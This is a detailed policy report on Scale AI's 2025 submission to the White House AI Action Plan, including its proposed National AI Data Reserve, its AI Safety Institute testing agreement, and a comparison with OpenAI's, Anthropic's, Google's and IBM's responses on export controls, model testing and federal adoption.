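# Scale AI's 2025 submission to the White House AI Action Plan

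## The White House request and Scale AI's position before it, January to March 2025

In March 2025 the American company Scale AI sent the White House recommendations for national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Scale prepares the data on which other companies train AI models, and it also tests finished models. The White House had asked the public what should go into its "AI Action Plan", which it published on 23 July 2025. Scale was one of several hundred organisations that answered. Its recommendations came under four headings (Protect, Promote, Unleash and Innovate) and included, among other things, a central store of federal data called the National AI Data Reserve. Scale had been arguing parts of the same case in Washington since 2023. It also did business with many of the parties concerned, including AI developers, the Defense Department and the government institute that tested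 AI models.

### The request for information

The process began with Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. Three days earlier he had revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. In the new order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this. The same officials had to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify anything that stood in the way of the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, which were relevant to Scale AI because it sold AI to agencies.

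The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked for ideas through a request for information (RFI), a non-binding notice seeking public views. It appeared on 6 February as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), because a coordination office at the foundation collected the responses. OSTP suggested about twenty topics, including chips, data centres, energy, open-source models, cybersecurity, privacy, safety standards, defence, education, intellectual property, procurement and export controls. Respondents could raise anything else relevant to AI policy, and OSTP encouraged them to propose concrete actions. Each person or organisation could send one response of at most 15 pages by 15 March.

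The coordination office, NITRD, later posted 10,068 responses, with a disclaimer that they do not represent the government's views. When the White House announced the archive in April, OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, took the "huge volume" as a sign of public interest in AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to sort the archive for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). It found that individuals had sent 93% of the responses, that about 95% of those related to copyright, and that more than 90% were extremely short and had no policy substance. The remainder included 721 submissions from organisations, from which IFP extracted 4,784 separate recommendations. AI companies that do not develop the most advanced models, presumably including Scale, tended to write about government procurement and the market effects of AI.

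A response to an RFI has less legal weight than a comment on a proposed regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that proposes a rule must consider the comments it receives before issuing the final version. OSTP was not writing a rule, and promised only to consider the responses. After the plan's release, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that it did not have the force of law. A response also could not win a contract, because procurement rules barred the government from accepting one as an offer.

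OSTP required every respondent to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the submission's contents without attribution. This makes influence hard to trace. A passage in the plan that resembles a company's proposal may come from that company, from another company with the same idea, or from officials who already held the view.

Research on the effect of comments is mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work by Yackee and colleagues, who found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. It also cites Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Those studies concern rules, so they apply only loosely to an RFI. Tran and colleagues' own study is more relevant because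 it covers 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI dockets, including RFIs. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. This suggests that companies' comments tend to rely more on assertion or on the company's own standing.

### Scale AI in early 2025

Alexandr Wang founded Scale in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at MIT, as he recounted in a May 2025 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, published as *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (CSIS, 2025). He said AI depends on algorithms (the designs of the neural networks), computing power and data. OpenAI and DeepMind were working on algorithms and Nvidia on computing power, but he saw few people working on data. Scale's early customers included Waymo, Toyota and General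 Motors, which wanted to build self-driving cars. A customer might need 50,000 labelled pictures of traffic lights, from every angle and in all weather, to train its software. Scale then moved into language models, working first with OpenAI on GPT-2 and later with Google, Meta and others, and its work shifted from labelling pictures towards producing expert material. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, an article for the news site Semafor, that Scale's workforce included hundreds of thousands of contractors around the world.

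Scale's customers were AI laboratories, large companies and governments. According to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025), Scale took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Weinberg and Huang reported in *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale* that the company had told prospective investors to expect more than $1 billion for 2024. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Wang at CSIS, called the defence business "pretty sizable" and the commercial one "very, very sizable".

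Scale had worked for the federal government since 2020. Wang recalled that some investors questioned the military work and that some employees left over it. In 2024 the Defense Department gave the company a one-year contract to devise a way to test the department's large language models, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. By May 2025 Scale was also working on Thunderforge, a project with the Defense Innovation Unit and US Indo-Pacific Command that brings AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) into military planning.

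The company's policy advice had long matched what it sold. In *Framework for Successful Government AI Adoption*, Scale AI (2023) told every agency to draw up a strategy for AI-ready data, which is data that people have cleaned, labelled and organised so that AI systems can use it. It recommended faster routes to a contract, such as Tradewinds, a Defense Department marketplace through which Scale had recently won one. It also wanted the government to require testing of any large language model on a government network.

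That proposal would require stricter tests for riskier uses. A model that helps analyse intelligence for a critical mission would have to meet a higher standard than one that compiles routine reports, and each agency would set the standard for its own uses. Scale applied the requirement only to AI that the government deployed, not to the private market.

### The open letter of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post with the message "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." It pointed readers to a plan that Scale AI published as an open letter on its website. Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023, Wang wrote, and this was no longer so. He asked the new administration to take five steps, beginning in its first 100 days:

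1. Move federal AI spending towards computing power and data, then exceed China's spending on putting AI to use.
2. Set up a task force across agencies to review the regulations that affect the AI workforce.
3. Require all federal agencies to become fully AI-ready by 2027.
4. Have the new National Energy Council launch a plan for the cheapest energy and electricity in the world.
5. Regulate AI by sector and by use, with agency heads looking for gaps in existing rules and the standards agency NIST developing ways to test AI systems.

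Most of the numbers concern the first step. Wang wrote that China's government spends about ten times as much as the US government on AI implementation and adoption. The leading technology companies put roughly 60% of their AI investment into compute (chips and the data centres that house them), 30% into data and 10% into algorithms. The US government puts roughly 90% into algorithms. In his interview with Albergotti, Wang said that by algorithms he meant work such as academic and theoretical research, and that the remaining 10% of the government's investment went to compute and data.

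With a budget of $100, the industry mix puts $60 into compute, $30 into data and $10 into algorithms. The federal mix, as Wang described it, puts $90 into algorithms and leaves $10 for compute and data. Data therefore gets at most $10, or about $3.30 if the government splits the money between compute and data two to one, as industry does. Adopting the industry mix would at least triple federal spending on data, and would multiply it by nine if the two-to-one split holds. It would also cut spending on algorithms from $90 to $10 unless the total budget grew. To keep spending $90 on algorithms under the industry mix, the government would need a total budget of $900. Wang called for more money overall but named no sum.

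He gave no source for the tenfold figure or for either set of percentages, and no year or definition that would let a reader reconstruct them. He credited the figures for the second step, up to 50 million new jobs and $15.7 trillion of global output by 2030, only to "estimates". The 30% for data is especially hard to check. The research group Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, Anthropic, Minimax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for payments to data suppliers.

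Even if the percentages are right, companies and governments have different reasons to spend money on AI. A company that trains models to sell must buy chips and data in bulk, whereas a government may choose to fund research that no company would, and a research grant can also pay for computing time or a dataset. Wang made a better argument in the CSIS interview, where he said that progress from the first GPT to GPT-3 came from putting more data and compute into the same algorithm. But he also conceded there that Chinese laboratories had matched the leading American models with far fewer chips. He gave much of the credit to algorithmic advances, along with data, which supports his case for data but weakens his case against research.

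Scale sold data, so it also stood to gain. Albergotti acknowledged that some critics saw "self-interested hype" in such ideas, but thought it a huge mistake to dismiss them for that reason. Scale's commercial interest is a reason to want a source for the figures, though it does not make them wrong. The third step has a similar gap, because Wang set a date for agencies to be AI-ready but gave no cost and no test of whether an agency was ready.

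### The dispute over the "AI war"

Wang had used the phrase for some time. His essay "The AI War and How to Win It" is in the record of the House Armed Services Committee's July 2023 hearing, *Man and Machine*. The sharpest public challenge came a month after the letter, on 23 February 2025, when Axios journalist Felix Salmon asked the audience at the Web Summit technology conference in Doha whether they agreed that America must win the AI war. Fewer than half a dozen people did, according to Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025), or just two, according to *America's AI war* (2025), an openly hostile report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT World. By either count, almost everyone who voted disagreed, though a show of hands at one conference is little evidence of opinion elsewhere.

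Salmon asked from the stage what America was fighting for. Wang answered that nearly every country would build its AI on either an American or a Chinese technology stack, the layers of hardware and software that make up a working AI system, and that the critical question was which ideologies were "baked into the technology". Salmon then brought up Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance. He asked whether a country in the Middle East, Europe or Africa had a good option at all if the US government could probably reach data on American systems and the Chinese government could probably reach data on Chinese ones. According to TRT World, Wang replied that American technology was better and closer to the values of free speech. His reply gave a reason to prefer American technology but did not address the concern about government access to data. Wang also conceded to Axios that AI should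 reflect the cultural differences between countries, and said that Scale worked on this. On the day of the debate, Qatar signed a five-year agreement with Scale for AI tools and training in its government services.

Wang explained the stakes more fully at CSIS in May. He said the contest was for economic and military strength, and that because AI systems improve so fast, an early lead might compound until the winner took most of the gains. The case for calling the competition a war depends heavily on this possibility, because if several countries can prosper with AI, one country's progress does not have to mean another's defeat.

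### The agreement with the AI Safety Institute

On 10 February 2025, four days after OSTP's notice, Scale announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI was the part of NIST responsible for developing tests and guidelines for advanced AI (NIST 2024). The government had set it up after the Biden order that Trump revoked three weeks before Scale's announcement. FedScoop reported that Scale was the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on AISI's behalf.

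Under the terms Scale AI published, AISI and Scale's research arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab, would design the evaluations together, and Scale would run them. Developers of any size could voluntarily submit a model for testing before release. The tests might measure general abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale compared them to college readiness tests. The lab had also worked on tests of knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks, but Scale did not list those subjects among its examples for the agreement. At CSIS, Wang described the basic method as running a model through a very large number of prepared tasks, from a sum to a complex legal review, and checking how well it does on each.

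The developer would decide whether to share the results with AISI and similar institutes abroad, which would let one round of testing serve several governments. Until then, AISI's voluntary testing had relied on agreements with large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to new models before and after release. The new route spared the government the cost of building its own testing operation, but the government would receive only the results that developers chose to share.

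Scale AI presented itself as an independent tester, and it was independent in that developers would no longer be testing their own models. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had all worked with Scale on their models, so the company might end up testing its customers' models, or models trained on data it had supplied. Its announcement contained no rule for handling such a conflict of interest.

The scheme was also looser than the compulsory testing Scale had recommended in 2023. The two positions are compatible, because the 2023 recommendation covered software on government networks and the agreement covered models that developers were preparing to release. In his January letter, Wang had asked NIST for testing standards without specifying who, if anyone, would have to meet them, so Scale still had to decide that when it wrote to OSTP.

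## What Scale AI proposed, March and April 2025

This account of Scale AI's submission to OSTP relies on the summary on the company's website, which explains the four headings in a paragraph each, without costs or dates. The summary leaves open whether anyone should have to test AI models. On 9 April, Alexandr Wang gave a fuller list of measures in testimony to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. That list overlaps with the submission but has different headings, and its details come only from the testimony.

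### The four headings

Under Protect, Scale AI asked the administration to review all existing export controls (rules that restrict the sale of technology, here mainly advanced chips, to other countries) before adding new ones. It also asked for stronger enforcement of existing controls, as did IFP (2025) in its response to OSTP. Scale set no deadline for the review, although Wang told the committee in April that Chinese chips were quickly closing the gap with foreign ones. If he was right, a long delay in adding new controls would be harmful.

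Promote was about supplying allies. Scale thought that the United States had neglected this part of its policy and that countries might have to choose between Western and Chinese technology within a year. It argued that those choosing American technology should get "full access" to it. Scale did not define the phrase, which could mean anything from paid use of a model to the newest chips. Wider access makes it harder to keep technology from adversaries, because American officials cannot easily inspect data centres abroad.

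In April Wang supported this proposal with the example of 5G mobile networks, where he said China had gained influence because Washington did too little to promote American technology. The comparison is weak because the United States had no large maker of 5G radio equipment to promote. Huawei's main Western rivals were Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. American companies have far more to sell in AI, so the case for promoting American AI is stronger than the 5G example suggests.

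Under Unleash, Scale argued that a country benefits from AI by using it, and that the US government had fallen behind China's in using it. Others also wanted faster adoption. *Comments to OSTP on Development of AI Action Plan* (2025), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, asked the administration to have agencies write adoption strategies for their sectors.

Innovate combined regulation with jobs. Scale wanted rules that "maximize" innovation while keeping "proper guardrails", and a workforce able to train, fine-tune (adapt a trained model to a particular task) and evaluate AI systems. It compared these skills to coding in the 1990s, but its own figures are a reason for caution about that comparison. Wang testified that Scale's marketplace for such work paid out nearly $500 million in 2024. Even if only 200,000 of its hundreds of thousands of contractors shared the money, they would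 have earned about $2,500 each on average, so it was probably occasional work for most of them.

### From "Protect" to "Dominate"

Wang (2025), in *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, gave the committee four pillars called Dominate, Unleash, Innovate and Promote. Dominate, which was about data, had replaced Protect. Wang credited export controls with helping to preserve the American lead in computing power "for the time being", but he made no recommendations about them, perhaps because a different House committee, Foreign Affairs, handles them. But Scale AI's *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), a July blog post, also omits Protect, listing the "essential priorities" of the company's submission as Promote, Unleash and Innovate. Export controls were therefore probably the part of the submission that mattered least to Scale.

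### The National AI Data Reserve

Wang argued that the country that wins on data "will almost certainly win the AI race". He said AI systems can use almost none of the US government's data, though the government may produce more than anyone else. His proposed National AI Data Reserve would hold all relevant government data for every agency's AI programmes. Agencies would make all their data AI-ready and connect to the reserve through shared infrastructure. Congress would pay for a continuing supply of data and might use tax credits or partnerships to encourage companies to produce more. Wang said the Defense Department was already working on its own version. He probably meant the Centralized Data Repository that Scale AI had described in 2023.

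He did not explain how the reserve would work, but one of his examples, faster permits, suggests how it might. Suppose a company wants to build a power line across federal land. The agency in charge has to know about wetlands, protected species and archaeological sites along the route. Other agencies may have studied the same ground years ago and kept the results as scanned documents. To fill the reserve, staff or contractors would turn the scans into searchable text and label each study with its place, date, subject and outcome, using one format for all agencies. They would also record who may see each study. An AI agent could then find every earlier study within five miles of the route, list the surveys still missing and draft part of the review for an official to check.

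Permitting is an easy case because little of this material is personal, but health, benefit and tax records are much harder. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars agencies from disclosing a person's records without written consent unless an exception applies, and separate laws protect tax returns and census answers. Wang did not say whether the reserve would include such records or whether Congress should change these laws.

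Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, objected at the same hearing that companies had trained AI on Americans' personal information without their knowledge or consent (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Converting Energy into Intelligence*, 2025). He wanted a law to limit how much consumer data anyone collects, uses and shares. He was speaking of technology companies, but the same principle would count against pooling personal records in a government data store.

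Secrecy is another problem. Wang said in June that the reserve should start with national security data, according to *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang says US is trailing China on data* (Combs, 2025). Classified files cannot sit in the same store as permit applications, so the government would need at least two reserves on separate networks. Records that reveal little on their own can also expose a secret when combined. For example, a list of fuel deliveries and a list of staff transfers might together reveal a deployment. Storing data centrally also means an intruder has to breach only one system to reach it all.

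The GenAI Collective's *Comment on FR Doc # 2025-02305* (2025) proposed a similar "National Data Store" with partitioned data, limited access points and an independent board as safeguards. Another option is to leave the records with the agencies and centralise only the catalogue and the format. That would be enough for the power line, but would make training one model on all the records harder.

Old records may also be wrong or out of date, and an agent that relies on a 1995 wetland survey will repeat the survey's mistakes. Making all government data AI-ready would mean correcting and labelling many files that no AI programme needs. Wang did not estimate the cost. It would be more practical to choose a few uses and prepare the data they require.

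Beijing's city government has built something comparable. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the city's public data system had collected more than 700 billion entries and created 1.3 billion labels, and that the city had opened 18,000 datasets to the public. The system also had more than 2,400 governance rules, which suggests how much administration it involves. A large central system is evidently possible, but these totals don't measure whether it makes AI work better.

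Wang also left unclear who could use the reserve. He described it as a hub for the government's own AI programmes, but he also wanted public money to help the private sector gain an "asymmetric data advantage". If AI companies could train on the reserve, it might improve American models more, but companies would be using public records to build private products. The reserve would then need much stronger safeguards than if only agencies could use it.

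### Agentic government

Under "Unleash", Wang asked Congress to require every agency to start at least one agency-wide "Agentic Government" programme within a year. Staff would move from making decisions to overseeing AI agents. He suggested using agents to clear regulatory backlogs, process permits, plan military operations and gather intelligence from public sources.

Wang said this work "starts with" the data reserve. But the government could hardly finish a reserve of all its data within a year, so the first programmes would have to use data that agencies had already organised. This makes the proposal easier to carry out, and also means agentic government depends less on the reserve than Wang suggested.

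A deadline could push agencies past the pilot stage, but without a test of success, an agency could comply by renaming a chatbot. Wang did not attach such a test to the one-year mandate, though three weeks later he said at CSIS that the military should deploy AI quickly but with "the right test and evaluation". The mandate would also need to define oversight, because an official who must approve 240 agent decisions in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each.

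To justify the mandate, Wang claimed that no federal agency had "truly made progress" in using AI meaningfully, despite identifying more than 1,700 uses. His source, FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024), describes more progress than that. Agencies had listed 1,757 uses, up from 710 a year earlier. Many were already in operation, though others were still in development or had ended. The list did not itemise Defense Department or classified uses.

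In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025), then the government's chief information officer, gave the examples of patent examiners using AI to find relevant documents and the Veterans Benefits Administration using it to detect fraudulent changes to payment details. GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 in 2023 (*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, 2025). Wang's claim was therefore too strong. He could fairly have said that the lists do not establish that AI has changed how any agency works, because they count uses and not results.

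### Regulation and measurement

In an October 2024 letter to Congress, Scale AI (2024) had asked lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying technology. Wang repeated this in April, comparing AI to a laptop, which people can use for research or for hacking. He said the government regulates the hacking and not the laptop. Under this approach, a banking regulator would handle AI in lending and a health regulator would handle AI in diagnosis. Agencies would also fill any gaps in their rules, whereas Wang's January letter had asked them only to look for gaps.

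This approach draws on what regulators already know and spares harmless uses. It is less suited to dangers that are not specific to one sector, such as the theft of a powerful model or a model that helps anyone who asks to design a weapon. Scale recognised such dangers elsewhere. It supported export controls, which restrict chips regardless of their intended use, and its agreement with AISI covered testing models before release.

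Wang also wanted "one single federal AI governance standard". He said states had considered more than 700 AI bills in 2024, with inconsistent definitions and different ways to prove compliance. Most bills never become law, so that number overstates the burden, but even a few conflicting laws can be expensive for a small company. A single standard implies preemption, meaning federal law would override state laws, although Wang did not ask for it by name. If Congress blocked state laws before agencies had found and filled the gaps in federal rules, people could lose protection in the meantime.

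Under Promote, Scale had sought access for allies in March, but the April testimony was about measurement. Wang wanted NIST to have more resources to develop AI standards, and the United States to spread NIST's methods through a network of AI safety institutes from ten countries. He also wanted to keep China out of the network, which makes it harder to call the result a global standard. In May he described DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, both Chinese, as "world-class models".

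### The claims about China

Wang told the committee that China led in data, the United States led in computing power, and the two were tied in algorithms. He presented this as Scale's view and did not give a common measure for the comparison.

China has a large state programme for data. Wang said it was building seven bases for data annotation, the labelling work that Scale also does. One of his sources, Global Times' *China to build data labeling bases nationwide to promote AI devt* (2024), announced the policy without naming the cities, but MLex's *Seven Chinese cities selected to pilot AI data annotation development* (2024) confirms his list. The government also decided to support promising labelling companies, according to *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By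 mid-2026 about 140,000 people worked in annotation in the seven cities, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026).

The claim that China leads is harder to establish. Scale's marketplace alone had more contributors than the seven Chinese cities, though many of them probably worked part-time. Wang said that China spends billions of dollars a year on AI-ready data, but his only stated source was Scale's analysis of public materials, and he did not compare the figure with what American companies spend. Combs reported that he also told the audience in June that the United States has "much more" military data than China. His claim that China leads makes more sense as one about organisation, because China's government has done more to collect and label data for AI.

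The Chinese programme also has weaknesses. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of a draft Chinese annotation standard, the translators explain that the standard's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Data annotated to that standard could be less useful for a model meant to answer freely. In June 2026, China's data agency was still planning measures against annotation bottlenecks, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026).

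Several other claims in the testimony do not match their sources. Wang said that the Chinese army had issued 81 contracts to language-model companies in the first half of 2024. His source, *China's public sector accelerates AI adoption in 2024* (Jiang, 2024), reports 81 contracts across all public procurement. Buyers in energy, telecoms, finance and scientific research accounted for 55 of them. Even if the army had issued the other 26, Wang's number would be about three times too high.

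He also said that China would spend at least $110 billion on chip manufacturing in 2025. That figure is the forecast for worldwide spending on chipmaking equipment in SEMI's *Global Fab Equipment Investment Expected to Reach $110 Billion in 2025* (2025). The industry association expected China to spend $38 billion, 24% less than the year before but still more than any other country.

Wang also said, incorrectly, that Chinese authors wrote half of all published papers on foundational chip research. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global chip research*, they contributed to 34% of all papers on chip design and manufacture between 2018 and 2023, and to half of those in the top 10% by citations. The second figure arguably supports Wang better than his own claim does, because it is about influential research.

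Chinese cities have reported impressive results from using AI in government. Shenzhen Government Online, the city's website, credited AI with cutting document review time by 90%. But a Chinese study that CSET translated described large models in government as still in an "initial exploratory stage", even though at least 56 suppliers had products in government use. China may well have been ahead of the United States, but Wang did not compare the two countries' results.

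### The conflict of interest

Scale stood to gain from nearly everything it proposed. Wang openly described the company's business at the start of his testimony. Each proposal also has arguments in its favor that do not depend on Scale's interests.

| Proposal | What Scale could gain | The case for it regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Review export controls first | Fewer new obstacles to its work abroad | Unenforced rules achieve little |
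| Full access for allies | More sales to foreign governments such as Qatar's | Countries that cannot buy American AI may buy Chinese AI |
| Data reserve and AI-ready data | Contracts to label and organise data | Agencies hold useful records that others cannot find or combine |
| One agentic programme per agency | Contracts to build agents, as in Thunderforge | A deadline may move agencies beyond pilots |
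| Use-based rules and a single standard | Fewer demands on the AI laboratories that are its customers | Sector regulators know their fields, and conflicting laws waste money |
| More resources for NIST | Demand for the evaluations it sells | Buyers need reliable ways to compare AI systems |
| Flexible workforce policies | Lower costs for a marketplace that relies on contractors | Rules written for older jobs may not fit this work |

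The objection is most serious for the data reserve, because Scale identified a national shortage of what it supplies and asked the government to pay for more. One answer is that Wang was concerned about data before the company existed, and people who know a problem well often sell a solution to it. That makes his diagnosis more credible, but it does not justify making all federal data AI-ready or show how much of the work should go to contractors. The government could limit the conflict of interest by opening the work to competition, publishing the costs and comparing suppliers' offers with the cost of doing the work in-house. Agencies have that capacity, since they had developed about half of their reported AI uses themselves, according to Martorana.

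## How other companies answered the same request, February and March 2025

Scale AI's larger peers also answered OSTP. IBM (2025) submitted its response on 28 February and Anthropic (2025) on 6 March. OpenAI's response, signed by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025), and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request* (2025) followed on 13 March. All four companies wanted the government to adopt AI faster, but they disagreed about chips, testing and state laws.

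In the table, "absent" for Scale means only that Scale AI's public summary omits the subject.

| Question | Scale AI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Review existing controls before adding more, and enforce them better | Keep three tiers of countries but admit more to the top tier | Control more chips and some model weights | Reduce the burden on cloud providers and speed up licensing |
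| Federal adoption | More government use, without specific measures | Faster security approval | Audit of all work with text, images, audio and video | Simpler procurement and interoperable products |
| Government data | Absent; the April testimony proposed the data reserve | Digitise records for developers | No request to open records for AI training | Release datasets for commercial training |
| Test and evaluation | Absent; the testimony sought more resources for NIST | Voluntary federal "front door" | Government capacity for national security testing | Voluntary NIST evaluations and private evaluators |
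| State laws | Absent; the testimony sought one federal standard | Relief for companies that use the front door | No request | Preemption for the most advanced models |
| Copyright | Absent | Protect fair use | No request | Protect fair use and data mining |
| Energy | Absent; the January letter sought a national plan | Transmission lines and special economic zones | 50 additional gigawatts by 2027 | Permitting and grid reform |

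### Chips and the diffusion rule

Much of the disagreement about chips concerned the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule the Commerce Department issued in the last week of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three tiers. Companies could sell advanced chips to 18 close allies in Tier 1 with few limits, but almost none to Tier 3, which was made up of China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Most countries were in Tier 2, where the department capped the computing power each could import. Poland was in Tier 2, as was Qatar, which had signed its agreement with Scale in February.

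OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but change which countries belonged in them. Lehane proposed opening Tier 1 to countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed little risk of passing chips to China. Tier 2 would contain only countries that had previously failed to prevent such leaks, and he proposed removing the national caps. Poland would probably move up under this test. Qatar's placement is less clear because it is not a democracy, and Lehane did not specify who would judge a country's commitment. He also suggested extending the controls on China to more chips and to the components for making them.

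Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, beginning with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to sell in China within the existing limits. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for the initial training of a model but very good at generating text. That strength matters because developers increasingly improve models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good answers, which requires generating a lot of text.

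Anthropic also objected to an exception for small orders. A buyer in a Tier 2 country could order just under 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a government review, and the order did not count towards the country's cap. Ten front companies could therefore buy almost 17,000 chips between them. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold. IBM wanted the exception to be easier to use, and asked the department to confirm that sellers could go through distributors if they knew who the final customer was.

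In a submission from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2025) agreed that the H20 was well suited to running models, but took this as a sign that the controls were doing little to slow China while driving customers away from American companies. Omaar still wanted to extend the controls to memory, packaging and other inputs that Chinese chipmakers buy abroad.

Scale's proposal to review existing controls first would have delayed any decision on the H20 and let sales continue in the meantime. Scale's request for better enforcement was less controversial. Anthropic and Google also wanted more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, found support for strengthening the bureau in most of the submissions it compared.

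The companies also disagreed about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without paying to train it. Anthropic therefore wanted export controls on some weights and much better security at AI laboratories. IBM wanted export controls only on hardware, because it hoped developers abroad would build on American models with freely available weights.

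### Who should test AI models

Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, American or foreign, for abilities that threaten national security. It asked the administration to keep AISI and to have NIST develop the tests with defence and intelligence agencies. Testing would require specialist staff and computers cleared for classified work.

Some of Anthropic's evidence came from its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it reported had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. It had also found that R1, a freely available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic did not consider R1 capable enough to be a national security threat. But a foreign developer may never volunteer a model for testing, which is a good reason for the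 government to be able to test models itself. Anthropic also said the government should require developers to test for critical risks if evidence of them emerged.

OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement in which a company would deal with a single "front door" at the Commerce Department, possibly a redesigned AISI. That office could arrange testing at secure federal sites and share classified intelligence about threats. In return, the company would get an easier route to government contracts, protection from some liability and relief from state laws on the security of advanced models. Lehane gave the example of California's SB 1047, which the state's governor had vetoed in 2024. He acknowledged that overriding state laws would require an act of Congress.

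Lehane did not specify what a company would have to do to qualify for the relief, which weakens the proposal. If joining were enough, a developer could avoid a state's safety requirements without meeting a federal standard instead. Congress could fix this by making the relief conditional on particular tests or security measures.

Scale AI preferred the division of labour in its agreement with AISI, in which the government sets the standards and independent companies do the testing. In its October 2024 letter, Scale AI had also asked Congress to authorise AISI in law, so that lawmakers could set its long-term direction and oversee it. Scale and Anthropic therefore both wanted the institute to survive, but they differed on how much testing the government should do itself.

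Scale's approach makes sense for mathematics or coding, where a contractor can write the questions and check the answers. It works less well for weapons, because judging whether an answer would help someone build one may require classified knowledge. Google proposed a sensible combination in which the government would test in areas where it has unique expertise, such as national security, and NIST would help develop a private evaluation industry. Google also wanted governments to accept one another's tests, so that developers would not have to repeat them in every country.

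IBM opposed mandatory third-party audits and preferred that companies voluntarily assess themselves, which would leave less work for evaluators such as Scale. There was also a technical reason to be careful about compulsory tests, since any particular tests that Congress wrote into law might soon be out of date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, described the science of AI safety and security in its *FMF Response* as still "nascent" and said many questions remained about how to test advanced models.

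### How to speed up federal adoption

Anthropic asked the government to identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add suitable AI tools. It suggested prioritising large programmes such as tax processing and veterans' healthcare. At the Social Security Administration, for example, officials might follow a disability claim from arrival to decision, find that staff spend hours summarising medical letters, and test an AI tool on that step. Anthropic expected this audit to expose the obstacles to adoption, but listing every such task across the government would be an enormous job.

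OpenAI saw slow security approval as one of the main obstacles to federal use of AI. Cloud software usually needs approval under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. Lehane said this took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for a commercial review. He proposed a faster route for suppliers that met certain criteria, and temporary waivers that would let agencies test tools with real data about a year earlier.

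Most of his suggested criteria concern security or ownership, such as a recent test in which outsiders try to break into the system. But one is that the supplier should have its own model in the top 20 on a recognised benchmark, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU. A benchmark ranking doesn't measure how well a product protects government data, and the criterion would favour OpenAI over companies that build products on other developers' models.

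In his testimony, Wang treated the data reserve as the foundation for AI agents in government, and Scale AI had asked in October 2024 for AI-ready data requirements at every agency. Preparing data first is harder to justify for language models, which can often read unlabelled letters and reports. Much of the work in Anthropic's audit could therefore begin before a reserve existed. Preparation matters more when an agent has to combine records that several agencies keep in different formats.

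IBM thought agencies could avoid some of this preparation by moving functions such as payroll and human resources onto shared commercial platforms. Many of these platforms already contain government data and have AI built in, so agencies could adopt AI without designing new systems.

Palantir (2025), which sells software for combining and analysing data, wanted each agency to launch a flagship AI project within nine months, according to Maginative's *Palantir Urges U.S. to Prioritize National Security and AI Adoption*. Of the other companies' proposals, this came closest to Wang's later request for an agentic programme at every agency within a year, so Scale was not the only company to propose a deadline.

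### Government data and the National Data Foundation

OpenAI and Google wanted the government to make public data available to developers. Lehane proposed digitising analogue-only government records, and suggested that developers who used them could help agencies draw policy insights from them. Google asked the government to release datasets useful for commercial training. Microsoft made a similar request, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. By contrast, Wang described the data reserve mainly as a resource for the government's own AI programmes.

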